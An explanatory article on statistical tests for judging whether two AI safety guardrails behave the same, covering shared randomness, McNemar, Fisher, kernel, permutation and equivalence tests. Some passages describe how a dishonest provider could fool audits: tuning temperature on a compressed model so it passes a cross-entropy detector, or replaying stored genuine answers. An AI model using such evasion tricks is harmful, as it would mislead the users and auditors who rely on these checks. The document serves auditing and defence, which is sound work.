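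Lee and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. They consider two independent samples of inputs and outputs, with inputs measured on a continuous scale so that none ever occurs twice. Any test that keeps its false alarm rate below 5% for every pair of equal systems then has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular difference. Useful tests become possible with extra assumptions, such as that similar inputs have similar output probabilities. A team that can run a guardrail repeatedly on one prompt has good reason to do so, because the theorem doesn't apply directly to that case.

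These problems also arise when A is less erratic. A guardrail that blocked every attack with probability 98.73% would have a self-disagreement of only 2.5%, like the reasoning guardrails described earlier. Its discordance with a guardrail that always missed the same 1.27% of attacks would also be 2.5%.

### Sharing the randomness

For the earlier pair of guardrails with verdict probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 on one prompt, shared random numbers reduced the discordance from 46% to 10%. No way of sharing randomness can reduce it further. If A blocks in 600 of 1,000 paired runs and B blocks in 700, at least 100 of B's blocks must be paired with an allow from A, however the runs are paired. In general, the discordance on a prompt is at least |p_A − p_B|.

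This is a special case of a theorem about any two probability distributions. The lower limit on the chance of a mismatch is their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of outcomes. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) gives a short proof. A guardrail with two verdicts has only two outcomes, so this distance is |p_A − p_B|.

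In a proof about yes-or-no outcomes, *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) uses a simple rule that reaches the limit. For guardrails, the rule would draw one random number between 0 and 1 for both, and each would block the prompt if the number is no higher than its own probability of blocking. In the example, both block the prompt if the number is 0.3, and neither does if it is 0.8. They disagree only if it falls between 0.6 and 0.7.

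Language model software usually adds random numbers to the logits instead, a method called Gumbel sampling. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, study how well two parties can match their random choices if they share random numbers but neither knows the other's probabilities. If the total variation distance between their distributions is *T*, the chance of a match is at least (1 − T)/(1 + T). For a distance of 0.1, this guarantees a match 82% of the time, while the theoretical best is 90%. With just two outcomes, their exact formula for Gumbel sampling simplifies to 1 − |p_A − p_B|, which is the theoretical best. A guardrail that draws between two words therefore reaches this limit with ordinary software, but one with a third verdict, such as sending the prompt to a human reviewer, may not.

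Sharing randomness doesn't reduce the discordance between A and B, because B makes no random draws to align with A's. The average of |p_A − p_B| over the 1,000 prompts is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, so the discordance stays at 18%. For A and a perfect copy of A, it would fall from 18% to zero. One run per prompt is then enough to distinguish B from a copy of A, which was impossible with independent runs.

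Discordance under a shared seed is harder to interpret for reasoning guardrails, because two guardrails with equal verdict probabilities could still disagree once their chains of thought diverge. Zero discordance would still be strong evidence of equality, but nonzero discordance might come from the different chains alone.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that sharing randomness changes only which outputs are paired together, so each guardrail still gives every output with its usual probability. This pairing makes the comparison less noisy. On the prompt with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the variance of the difference between the two verdicts falls from 0.45 to 0.09. In their experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on standard benchmarks, sharing randomness reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

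A shared seed can also reveal a difference that a statistical comparison misses. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a dishonest host that runs a compressed model and adjusts its temperature until the average cross-entropy of its output matches that of honest output, just as B matches A's block rate. Cross-entropy here measures how improbable the text is under the genuine model. A detector based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance, while the shared-seed method remained accurate.

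### Scores and thresholds

The same distinctions apply to scores. Two guardrails can have the same average score, the same histogram of scores over all prompts, the same score distribution on each prompt, or the same scores run by run. A score also contains more information than a verdict, because the team can get a different verdict from the same score by moving the threshold.

Suppose A scores 0.95 in nine runs out of ten and 0.2 in the tenth, and blocks when the score is above 0.5. A compressed copy scores 0.55 instead of 0.95 but is otherwise the same. At this threshold, their verdict probabilities are equal on every prompt. But if the team raises the threshold to 0.7 to reduce false alarms, A still blocks 90% of attacks and the copy blocks none.

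This happens because a verdict probability is only the chance that the score exceeds one particular threshold. Two score distributions are the same only if these chances are equal at every threshold. Chegini and colleagues found that most scores were close to 0 or 1 after the guardrail had reasoned, in which case moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would change few verdicts. The same move could change many verdicts for a guardrail that answers without reasoning.

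Greedy decoding hides differences in a similar way. Gao and colleagues object to audits that use it because such audits check only whether the two models have the same most likely tokens. If two guardrails give the shed question a 0.60 and a 0.95 probability of being blocked, both block it every time under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 one blocks it in 60% of runs and the other in 95%.

Checking every threshold would catch these cases, but the team has to do it separately for each prompt. Suppose B always scores 0.95 on its 900 prompts and 0.2 on the other 100. If the team pools the scores from all prompts, about 90% of each guardrail's scores are 0.95 and 10% are 0.2. Their block rates then agree at every threshold, even though B differs from A as much as before.

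A team can also make block rates equal on purpose by adjusting a threshold. If its new guardrail blocks 94% of attacks and the old one blocks about 90%, the team can raise the new one's threshold until the rates match. That may be a sensible way to set up a replacement, but the match doesn't show whether the two guardrails block the same attacks.

### When a verdict affects the next prompt

So far, the prompts have been fixed in advance. But in a conversation, a user whose question is blocked may rephrase it, and a blocked AI agent may try another tool. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that test scores on fixed inputs and records of an agent running without a guardrail can't always predict what happens when it runs with one. This is because one agent may stop after a block while another tries a new violation.

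Larsen and Skou (1989) introduced probabilistic bisimulation, a definition of equality for such interactive systems, in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)* and developed it further in a 1991 journal paper. Van Breugel, Mislove and colleagues (2005), in *Domain Theory, Testing and Simulation for Labelled Markov Processes*, describe such a system as a black box with buttons on the outside and a hidden state inside. Two states are equivalent if, for every button, they have the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent states. The definition is deliberately circular, so that the match must continue after every further press.

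For a guardrail, each prompt plays the role of a button. If the guardrail keeps no memory and its only output is "block" or "allow", the definition reduces to p_A(x) = p_B(x) for every *x*. If it reads the whole conversation, the probabilities must match after every possible history, including histories that a test with fixed prompts would never produce.

An outsider could in principle check this without looking inside the box. van Breugel and colleagues prove that two states are equivalent exactly when they pass every test of a certain kind with the same probability. Each test is a finite tree of button presses, which can branch to try different continuations from the same point. There are infinitely many such trees, though, and if the probabilities of passing any one of them differ by even one in a million, the states are not equivalent. Two guardrails with different weights would almost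 certainly fail this standard, even if no user could notice the difference.

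## Tests that look for a difference

A difference test starts from the null hypothesis that two guardrails are the same and looks for evidence against it. The simplest difference tests compare only block rates. They can't distinguish the earlier guardrail A, which blocks each of 1,000 attack prompts with probability 0.9, from guardrail B, which always blocks 900 of them and never blocks the other 100.

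### Comparing block rates

Suppose an old guardrail blocks 900 of 1,000 prompts and its replacement blocks 880. The two-proportion test divides the difference between the block rates by the typical size of a chance difference:

$$z = \frac{\hat p_A - \hat p_B}{\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)/N}}$$

The hats mark observed block rates, p̄ is the block rate over all 2,000 verdicts, and *N* is 1,000. If the true rates are equal, *z* falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 in about 5% of experiments. Here *z* is 1.43 and the p-value is 0.15, so the team can't reject the null hypothesis.

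The team sent the same prompts to both guardrails, but the formula assumes that all 2,000 verdicts are independent, as they would be if each guardrail had received its own random set. Most guardrails block the crudest attacks and often miss the subtlest, so their verdicts tend to agree, and chance differences are smaller than the formula assumes. *TRIAGE*, a guide to assessing clinical AI models, describes McNemar's test as the one designed for two classifiers run on the same data.

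McNemar's test ignores every prompt on which the verdicts agree. Suppose only the old guardrail blocks 35 of the prompts, and only the new one blocks 15. If their overall block rates are equal, a prompt with different verdicts is as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a fair coin. Write *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the two counts:

$$z = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{\sqrt{n_1+n_2}} = \frac{35-15}{\sqrt{50}} = 2.83$$

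The p-value is now 0.005. The block rates are still 90% and 88%, but the pairing has removed enough noise to make the drop clear.

When there are few discordant prompts, the choice between versions of the test can matter. The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of the formula for *z*. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared five versions across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs each. The exact version was meant to keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%, but its rate never exceeded 3.7%, and this excess caution reduced its power. The formula above had a false alarm rate over 5% in 29% of scenarios, though never over 5.4%. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, and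 it was almost as powerful as the formula. In one study of 161 cancer patients, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.053 and the mid-p version gives 0.035.

None of these versions distinguishes A from B. On average, only A blocks 90 of the 1,000 prompts and only B blocks another 90, so *z* is close to zero. If the team draws its prompts at random from the 1,000, with repeats allowed, McNemar's test rejects the null hypothesis in 5% of experiments, the same rate as for A and a perfect copy of A. If the team instead runs each of the 1,000 prompts once, the test rejects in only about 0.6% of experiments for A and B, but still in 5% for A and its copy. The rate is lower for A and B because B makes no random choices, so the difference between the two counts varies less than the formula assumes.

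More runs per prompt don't help if the team still adds up signed differences. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is the standard extension of McNemar's test to several runs per prompt, and Fagerland and colleagues point out that the two are algebraically the same when each prompt has one pair of verdicts. The extended test takes the difference in blocks on each prompt and sums these differences over all prompts. B blocks slightly more often than A on 900 prompts and much less often on 100, so the differences cancel in the sum however many times the team runs each prompt.

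### One prompt at a time

Testing each prompt separately avoids the cancellation. Suppose the team runs A and B nine times each on one prompt, and A blocks it every time and B never does. Fisher's exact test is based on all the ways of dividing those 18 verdicts into two groups of nine. There are 48,620, all equally likely if the guardrails are equally likely to block this prompt, and only two put all nine blocks in one group. The p-value is therefore 2/48,620, or about 0.00004.

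The team has to run this test on 1,000 prompts, though, and a 5% false alarm rate per prompt could flag 50 of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a prompt counts only if its p-value is below 0.00005. With eight runs of each guardrail, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00016, so no prompt could count. The team needs at least nine runs of each guardrail per prompt, or 18,000 runs in total. Even then, the test catches a prompt that B misses only if A blocks it all nine times, which happens 39% of the time, so the team would expect to catch about 39 of the 100 prompts that B misses.

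A more lenient correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged prompts. With this correction, six runs of each guardrail would usually be enough here, because dozens of prompts would show the same extreme split.

Fisher's test gives the team a list of prompts to investigate, which no overall test does. But it misses small differences spread over many prompts. Suppose a replacement blocks half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 85% of the time. Its overall block rate is 90%, the same as A's, so McNemar's test can't detect the difference. Fisher's test with nine runs per prompt and a Bonferroni correction can't detect it either, because it would need a prompt with nine blocks from one guardrail and none from the other, which would practically never occur.

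### Comparing scores

If the guardrails return scores, the team can compare the scores instead of the verdicts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of each guardrail's scores at or below each possible threshold. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any threshold.

In an earlier example, A scored 0.95 in nine runs out of ten and 0.2 in the tenth, while a compressed copy scored 0.55 instead of 0.95. At any threshold between 0.55 and 0.95, the shares of scores below the threshold differ by 90 percentage points, so the statistic is 0.9. The test easily detects this change, which McNemar's test would miss at a threshold of 0.5.

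But the statistic would also be 0.9 if the copy scored 0.94 instead of 0.95, a shift that would rarely matter. The energy distance takes the size of the shift into account. If *S* and *S*′ are two independent scores from A, and *T* and *T*′ are two from the copy, it is

$$2E|S-T| - E|S-S'| - E|T-T'|$$

The energy distance is twice the average gap between the two guardrails' scores, minus the average gap within each guardrail's own scores. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is 0.65 for the copy that scores 0.55 and 0.016 for the copy that scores 0.94. Given enough runs, a test based on it could reject equality in both cases, but the value shows which change is bigger.

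Both tests fail to detect the difference between A and B if the team pools scores from all the prompts, because the pooled scores look the same. To find it, the team has to compare scores prompt by prompt and combine the results so that opposite differences don't cancel.

### Two runs per prompt

Squaring the differences would stop them cancelling, but squaring the difference between single verdicts doesn't distinguish B from a copy of A. If *a* and *b* are one verdict from each guardrail, (a − b)² is 1 when they disagree and 0 when they agree. Its average is therefore the discordance, which is 18% whether A is compared with B or with a copy of itself.

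The remedy is to run each guardrail twice and multiply two separate differences. Call A's verdicts on a prompt *a*₁ and *a*₂, and B's *b*₁ and *b*₂. The runs are independent, so the mean of the product is the product of the means:

$$E[(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2)] = (p_A-p_B)(p_A-p_B) = D(x)^2$$

Noise in the first difference is unrelated to noise in the second, so it averages out, while a real difference between the guardrails has the same sign in both and remains.

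For a single prompt the product is 1, 0 or −1, which says very little. Over 1,000 prompts, the expected counts are:

| Product | A and B | A and a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 16 |
| 0 | 910 | 968 |
| −1 | 0 | 16 |

The average product is 0.09 for A and B and zero for A and its copy. This matches the earlier formula for discordance, which rearranges to

$$\text{average } D^2 = \text{discordance} - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_A + s_B)$$

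where *s*_A and *s*_B are the two self-disagreements, averaged over prompts. For A and B, that is 0.18 − ½(0.18 + 0) = 0.09. For a copy of A, chance would typically move the average product by about 0.006 in either direction, so a result of 0.09 leaves little room for doubt.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) uses the same reasoning about a large collection of coins. If half of them land heads on one toss, they could all be fair, or half could always land heads and half always tails. But if, over two tosses, a quarter of the coins show two heads, a quarter show two tails, and half show one of each, then nearly all the coins must be fair. Coins with fixed outcomes would never give a mixed result.

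Statisticians also use this estimator in genetics. *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (Chen and Qin, 2010) compares two groups of patients on thousands of genes when each group has few patients. For guardrails, each prompt corresponds to a gene, and each run through the whole prompt set corresponds to a patient. The test statistic multiplies results from different patients and leaves out the products of a patient's results with themselves, because those products add only noise. It works with two or more runs and uses every available pair.

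They contrast their test with methods that run a separate test for each gene and then look at the largest result. Adding up the evidence from all the genes works better when the differences are small and widespread. The replacement that blocks half the prompts 95% of the time and half 85% of the time has an average *D*² of only 0.0025. With nine runs of each guardrail on 1,000 prompts, the summed estimator would detect this difference in about 80% of experiments, while Fisher's test with a Bonferroni correction would almost never detect it on the same data.

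### The kernel test

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give a general method that includes the two-run estimator as a special case. It works on any kind of data, including text, as long as the user supplies a kernel, a function *k* that measures how similar two observations are. The test compares similarity within each sample with similarity between samples. If *y* and *y*′ are independent observations from one system, and *w* and *w*′ are independent observations from the other, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

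$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(y,y')] + E[k(w,w')] - 2E[k(y,w)]$$

The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, across a large family of functions. The kernel determines the family, and with a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

An unsuitable kernel makes the test miss things. If it compares only verdicts, scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD is twice the squared difference in block rates, which is zero for A and B. So the kernel has to include the prompt, and score 1 only if both the prompt and the verdict match. With two runs of each guardrail on one prompt, the unbiased estimate of Gretton and colleagues is then

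$$k(a_1,a_2) + k(b_1,b_2) - k(a_1,b_2) - k(a_2,b_1) = 2(a_1-b_1)(a_2-b_2)$$

For example, if A blocks twice and B allows twice, the two within-guardrail pairs match and the two mixed pairs don't, so the left side is 2. The right side is also 2 (2 × 1 × 1). The average over prompts is twice the average *D*², or 0.18 for A and B. If the team draws prompts at random instead of taking each in turn, two draws rarely share a prompt, so the MMD is smaller by a constant factor but still measures the same thing. Gao and colleagues' distance is also an MMD, with a kernel that compares longer texts.

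The team also needs a cutoff above which to reject the null hypothesis. Gretton and colleagues prove cutoffs that hold for any pair of distributions, but these are very conservative. With 100 runs of each guardrail on a single prompt, the better of their cutoffs leads to rejection only if the observed block rates differ by about 35 percentage points. The two-proportion test needs a difference of about 14 points when the rates are near one half. Gretton and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the cutoff from the data, for instance by resampling the combined observations.

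### Shuffling labels within each prompt

For guardrails, the most natural way to set the cutoff is a permutation test. If A and B have the same verdict probability on a prompt, then the labels on the four verdicts are arbitrary, and swapping them shouldn't matter. The team proceeds as follows:

1. Run each guardrail twice on every prompt and calculate the average product.
2. On each prompt, shuffle the labels of the four verdicts at random, so that two go to "A" and two to "B". Verdicts never move between prompts.
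3. Calculate the average product again, and repeat the shuffle 9,999 times.
4. Count the shuffles with an average at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

Only prompts with exactly two blocks among their four verdicts affect the outcome, since the product is zero for any other number of blocks. A shuffle assigns both blocks to the same guardrail a third of the time. In the comparison of A with a copy of itself, about 49 prompts have two blocks, and both come from the same guardrail in about a third of them, as expected by chance. For A and B, about 90 prompts have two blocks, and both come from the same guardrail in every one. No shuffle is likely to reproduce that, so the p-value is 0.0001, the lowest possible with 9,999 shuffles.

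*Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) studies the theory behind such tests. When observations share exactly the same prompt (the conditioning variable), shuffling within each prompt's group keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level, whatever statistic the team uses. A team could therefore compare scores instead of verdicts, or give more weight to dangerous prompts, as long as it chooses the statistic before seeing which guardrail produced which output.

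But the guarantee depends on the runs being exchangeable. If the team runs A on Monday and B on Friday, a change in server load could shift one guardrail's scores and cause a false alarm. If a service returns a saved verdict for a repeated prompt, repeated runs of the same guardrail always agree, which makes chance differences between the guardrails look real. So the team should alternate runs of A and B, and turn caching off if it can. It should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the p-value looks low produces extra false alarms.

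Testing is harder when a team only has logs, with last month's traffic through A and this month's through B, and few prompts appear in both months. Lee and colleagues prove that no useful test is possible without extra assumptions when inputs never repeat, and Kim and colleagues prove a similar limit when inputs repeat only rarely. The team can group similar prompts and shuffle within the groups, but has to compromise on how broad the groups are. Broad groups mix prompts that even a single guardrail would treat differently, so a change in the mix between months may look like a difference between the guardrails, while narrow groups contain too few verdicts to reveal a difference. More data can even make false alarms more common if the groups stay just as broad, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect differences among the prompts within them.

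*Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions* (Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach to data in many groups, such as medical results from many types of patient. It estimates a squared distance in each group and adds up the estimates, giving more weight to larger groups. An unbiased estimate requires at least four observations in a group, which is the number we get from running each of two guardrails twice.

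### Two tests for language model output

Two methods from 2025 deal with full text answers. Both would need changes before they could reliably compare guardrails.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether a paid service really runs the open model it advertises. The auditor has a genuine copy of that model and sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to the copy. The auditor uses the copy to score every answer by its log-rank. For each token in an answer, the copy lists all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the log-rank is the average logarithm of the token's position in that list. For each prompt, the auditor records where the service's score ranks among the copy's 100 scores, as a number between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the models are the same, the rank is equally likely to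 fall anywhere in that range. The auditor pools the ranks from 100 prompts and tests whether they are spread evenly.

One call per prompt keeps the audit cheap and makes it look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise it. Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that replaced some share of answers with those of another model, and averaged each test's power over all shares from zero to 100%. When the substitute was a version of Gemma compressed to 4 bits per weight, average power was 39% for their test, 21% for a kernel test and 2% for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used the same answers and scores as theirs but pooled the scores without first ranking them within each prompt, so its low power is good evidence that pooling raw scores across prompts hides real differences. None of the three tests could reliably detect versions of Gemma and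 Mistral compressed to 8 bits.

This method gets much less information from a guardrail that answers with one word. Suppose the old guardrail A blocks every prompt 90% of the time, while B always allows 10% of prompts and always blocks the rest. If the team uses A as the reference and ranks B's verdicts, with "block" above "allow", each "allow" gets a random rank in the bottom tenth and each "block" gets one in the top nine tenths. The pooled ranks are then perfectly even, so the test finds no difference. If the team instead uses B as the reference and ranks single runs of A, about 90 of the 1,000 ranks are exactly 0 and another 90 are exactly 1, and the test easily detects the difference.

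To use the method on guardrails, a team would therefore need to repeat the new guardrail's runs too, or at least test in both directions. It would also need to run the reference guardrail itself, so it could not compare two commercial services. For reasoning guardrails, it would have to rank verdicts or scores instead of the log-rank of the whole text, because two different models will almost always reason in different words even if they reach the same verdicts. Zhu and colleagues had a similar problem with formatting. The kernel test rejected one provider's Mistral model in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

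*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces perturbation analysis, which tests whether a change to the prompt or the model affects the answers to one prompt. The user collects, say, 20 answers before the change and 20 after. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar pairs of answers are. It compares the similarities among the original answers with those between original and new answers, then shuffles all 40 answers to find out how large a gap chance would produce. The test detects changes in meaning and ignores changes in wording, as a guardrail comparison should.

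However, the procedure leaves out the similarities among the new answers, which is a serious omission for verdicts. Suppose A blocks the question about picking a shed lock in 10 of 20 runs, and a replacement blocks it in all 20. A's verdicts match each other in 47% of pairs and match the replacement's in 50%. These rates are so close that the p-value is about 0.7, while Fisher's exact test gives 0.0004 for the same 40 verdicts. Swapping the roles, so that the replacement counts as the original, changes the p-value from perturbation analysis to 0.0002, because the replacement's verdicts all match each other but match A's in only half of pairs.

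The team could fix this by adding the missing similarities, scoring matching verdicts 1 and differing verdicts 0, and combining the three match rates as the kernel test does. The method handles one prompt at a time, so the team would also have to combine results across prompts. With both changes, the method becomes the within-prompt permutation test.

### When the test finds nothing

The earlier example of 14 blocks in 20 showed that data compatible with no change may also be compatible with a large one. Rauba and colleagues warn that failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't imply identical distributions, and their own results give an example. On a conference poster, they compare eight language models with a reference model, and only two have p-values below 5%. The other six include GPT-2, GPT-3.5 or both, and those two models can hardly both be the same as the reference.

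No choice of test removes this problem. Gretton and colleagues describe a case in which every test must fail. In a version adapted to language models, a fake service collects a million genuine answers to a prompt and replays them at random. An auditor who requests 1,000 answers will see no repeats about 60% of the time, and in that case the answers are a genuine sample. A larger audit would expose the fake, but the provider could store more answers.

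Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Suppose one guardrail blocks 90.0% of requests and another blocks 90.1%. With 1,000 verdicts from each, a two-proportion test would almost never detect this difference. With 1.4 million from each, it would detect it 80% of the time, and a service that handles a million requests a day could collect that many in a day and a half. Two guardrails with different weights almost certainly differ a little on some prompts, which makes the null hypothesis false, and whether the test rejects it depends largely on the sample size. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that the usual kernel test also takes exact equality as its null hypothesis. A team that wants to show that its replacement is close enough has to decide how large a difference it can accept, and then test whether the true difference is smaller than that.

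## Tests that establish equivalence within a margin

An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that two guardrails differ by at least a margin, M, the largest difference the team will accept, which it sets before seeing the data. The team can call the guardrails equivalent only if the data reject that hypothesis, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to switch guardrails. With only 20 prompts, a difference test will probably find no significant difference, but an equivalence test will almost certainly fail to show equivalence, because 20 prompts are too few to rule out a large difference.

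The standard method comes from research on generic drugs, whose makers have to show that the body absorbs a generic pill about as well as the original. In the 1980s, companies usually ran a difference test and called the pills equivalent if the result wasn't significant and the estimated power to detect an unacceptable difference was at least 80%. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) showed that this rule could penalize a company for running a better study.

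Schuirmann's example allows a difference of up to 20 units. Suppose a small study finds a difference of 10, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the result) of 6. Under the old rule, the pills are equivalent. If a more precise study also finds a difference of 10 but has a standard error of 2, the difference is statistically significant, so the pills are not equivalent under the old rule. Yet the second study is much better evidence that the true difference is below 20.

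### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's alternative, now known as TOST, splits the question in two. For guardrails, it works as follows:

1. Declare M.
2. Test the null hypothesis that the old guardrail's block rate is higher than the new one's by M or more, at the 5% level.
3. Test the null hypothesis that it is lower by M or more, also at the 5% level.
4. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject.

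If *d* is the observed difference and SE its standard error, both tests reject when

$$\frac{M-d}{SE} \ge 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d+M}{SE} \ge 1.645$$

These conditions hold exactly when the ordinary 90% confidence interval, from *d* − 1.645 SE to *d* + 1.645 SE, lies between −M and +M, so the team can check them by calculating that interval.

A 90% interval gives a 5% error rate because only misses in one direction can lead to a false finding of equivalence. Suppose the true difference is exactly M, so the guardrails just fail to be equivalent. The team wrongly declares them equivalent only if the upper end of the interval falls below M. A 90% interval misses the true value in 10% of experiments, and it lies too low in half of these, or 5% of all experiments.

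TOST reverses both conclusions in the pill example. The studies are small, so the multiplier is 1.81 instead of 1.645. The upper ends of the two intervals are 20.9 and 13.6, and only the more precise study shows equivalence.

The main criticism of TOST is that it is too strict when data are noisy. *Unbiased Bioequivalence Test* notes that the chance of passing falls to zero as the noise grows, even if the two products are identical. Schuirmann calculated that identical drugs pass less than 25% of the time when the standard error is half the margin. A procedure by Hauck and Anderson passes drugs more often because its p-value is the difference between the p-values of the two one-sided tests. But if those are 0.44 and 0.40, both far from significant, the procedure's p-value is 0.04 and the drugs pass. Schuirmann argued that an inadequate study should have no chance of showing equivalence. That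 seems right for guardrails too, especially since sending more prompts is usually far easier than recruiting more patients.

### Three comparisons with a 2-point margin

Suppose the team sends the same *N* prompts to both guardrails, once each. Let *b* be the number of prompts that only the old guardrail blocks and *c* the number that only the new one blocks. The difference in block rates and its standard error are

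$$d = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Here are three possible results with M set at 2 percentage points. The p-values come from McNemar's difference test.

| N | b | c | Difference (points) | 90% interval (points) | p-value | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.32 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 70 | 60 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 | 0.38 | Yes |
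| 50,000 | 1,850 | 1,650 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0007 | Yes |

The first two comparisons have similar p-values, so a difference test would treat them alike, but the first is compatible with a loss of 5 points and the second isn't. The first comparison could not have established equivalence within the margin, because its interval would have run from −3.3 to 3.3 even if its 16 disagreements had split evenly.

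In the third comparison, the guardrails are both significantly different and equivalent, because the true difference is almost certainly nonzero but below 2 points.

All three results concern only block rates, so the earlier guardrails A and B, which both block 90% of attacks but miss the rest in different ways, would also pass as equivalent. On 2,000 attacks, each would typically block about 180 that the other allows, which gives an interval of about −1.6 to 1.6 percentage points. To rule out a difference like theirs, the team would need a margin on a different measure, such as the average squared difference per prompt.

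### When the guardrails rarely disagree

The formula for the standard error is unreliable when *b* and *c* are small. If the guardrails agree on all 10 prompts in a test, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, even though 10 prompts are too few to show that the block rates are identical.

*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives an interval that avoids this. To test whether a difference of 3 percentage points belongs in the interval, for example, the method first finds the disagreement rates that would best fit the data if the true difference were 3 points. It then calculates the standard error from those rates instead of the observed ones. The 90% interval includes 3 points if that value is within 1.645 of these standard errors of the observed difference. Repeating this for other values gives the two ends of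 the interval.

For the comparison with 200 prompts, Tango's interval is −1.4 to 5.6, close to the simple one. The two intervals differ more when disagreements are few or all on one side. In one of Tango's simulations, with 30 pairs and disagreements in only one direction, the simple 95% interval contained the true difference 80% of the time, compared with 98% for Tango's. Japan's National Institute of Public Health distributes free Fortran code for the method.

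With no disagreements at all, the ends of Tango's 90% interval are

$$\pm\frac{2.71}{N+2.71}$$

where 2.71 is 1.645 squared. For 50 prompts, this is about 5 points either way. To show equivalence within 2 points, a team would need at least 133 prompts without a single disagreement. An exact calculation, like the one behind the rule of three, asks for 149, so Tango's interval is slightly lenient in this extreme case.

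Tango also describes a trial in which 44 contact lens wearers tried two methods of disinfection. One was effective for all 44 and the other for 43. In the original analysis, a p-value of 0.5 was taken as evidence that the methods were equivalent, which Tango rightly calls unacceptable. Tango's test gives a p-value of 0.044 for a margin of 10 points, and the data are consistent with a loss of up to 9.6 points. The test therefore also supports equivalence, but only because a 10-point margin is generous.

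### Missed attacks and false blocks

A guardrail can fail by allowing a harmful prompt or by blocking a harmless one, and an overall block rate can hide both failures. Suppose a team tests two guardrails on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless ones. The old guardrail alone blocks 50 of the harmful prompts, and the new one alone blocks 10. On the harmless prompts, the old guardrail alone blocks 10 and the new one alone blocks 50. The overall block rates are identical, and the 90% interval for their difference is −0.9 to 0.9 points, so the guardrails meet a 2-point equivalence margin. Yet the new guardrail misses 40 more harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 40 more harmless ones. On the harmful prompts alone, the 90% interval for the drop in block rate is 2.7 to 5.3 points, which is entirely outside the margin.

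The team should therefore test the two groups separately. It probably doesn't mind if the replacement catches more attacks than the original, so it doesn't need a two-sided margin. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the replacement is worse by less than M. For harmful prompts, the upper end of the 90% interval for *d* must be below M. For harmless prompts, where a higher block rate is the bad outcome, the lower end must be above −M. The two groups can have different margins.

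A guardrail that blocks everything would pass the first test, so the replacement has to pass both. Each test can still use a 5% significance level, because a replacement that is unacceptable on either group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing both. Requiring both passes lowers the power, which falls further if the team adds a separate test for each category of harm.

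Two-sided tests still make sense when the team expects no change. If it moves the same guardrail to another provider and the block rate rises by 5 points, something about the setup is different, even if the change looks like an improvement.

### Two studies from 2026

Two recent studies used these methods to test the behavior of language models rather than guardrails. Both gave the same prompts to two versions of a system and judged each answer safe or unsafe, so their designs are well suited to comparing guardrails.

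In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether six models stay equally safe inside larger programs called scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, the multi-agent scaffold adds a critic that reviews each answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts and combines the answers. Gringras registered a margin of 2 points in advance and scored 60,112 answers on four benchmarks.

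Across all models and benchmarks, ReAct and multi-agent each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. Both effects were statistically significant and also equivalent to no change, with 90% intervals of −1.2 to −0.3 for ReAct and −1.4 to −0.3 for multi-agent. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points.

Taking each benchmark separately, only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark were equivalent to using the model directly. The multi-agent scaffold's small overall effect combined a loss of 7.6 points on a test of social bias with a gain of 4.1 points on a test of truthfulness. These changes offset each other in real data, as missed attacks and false blocks did in the example.

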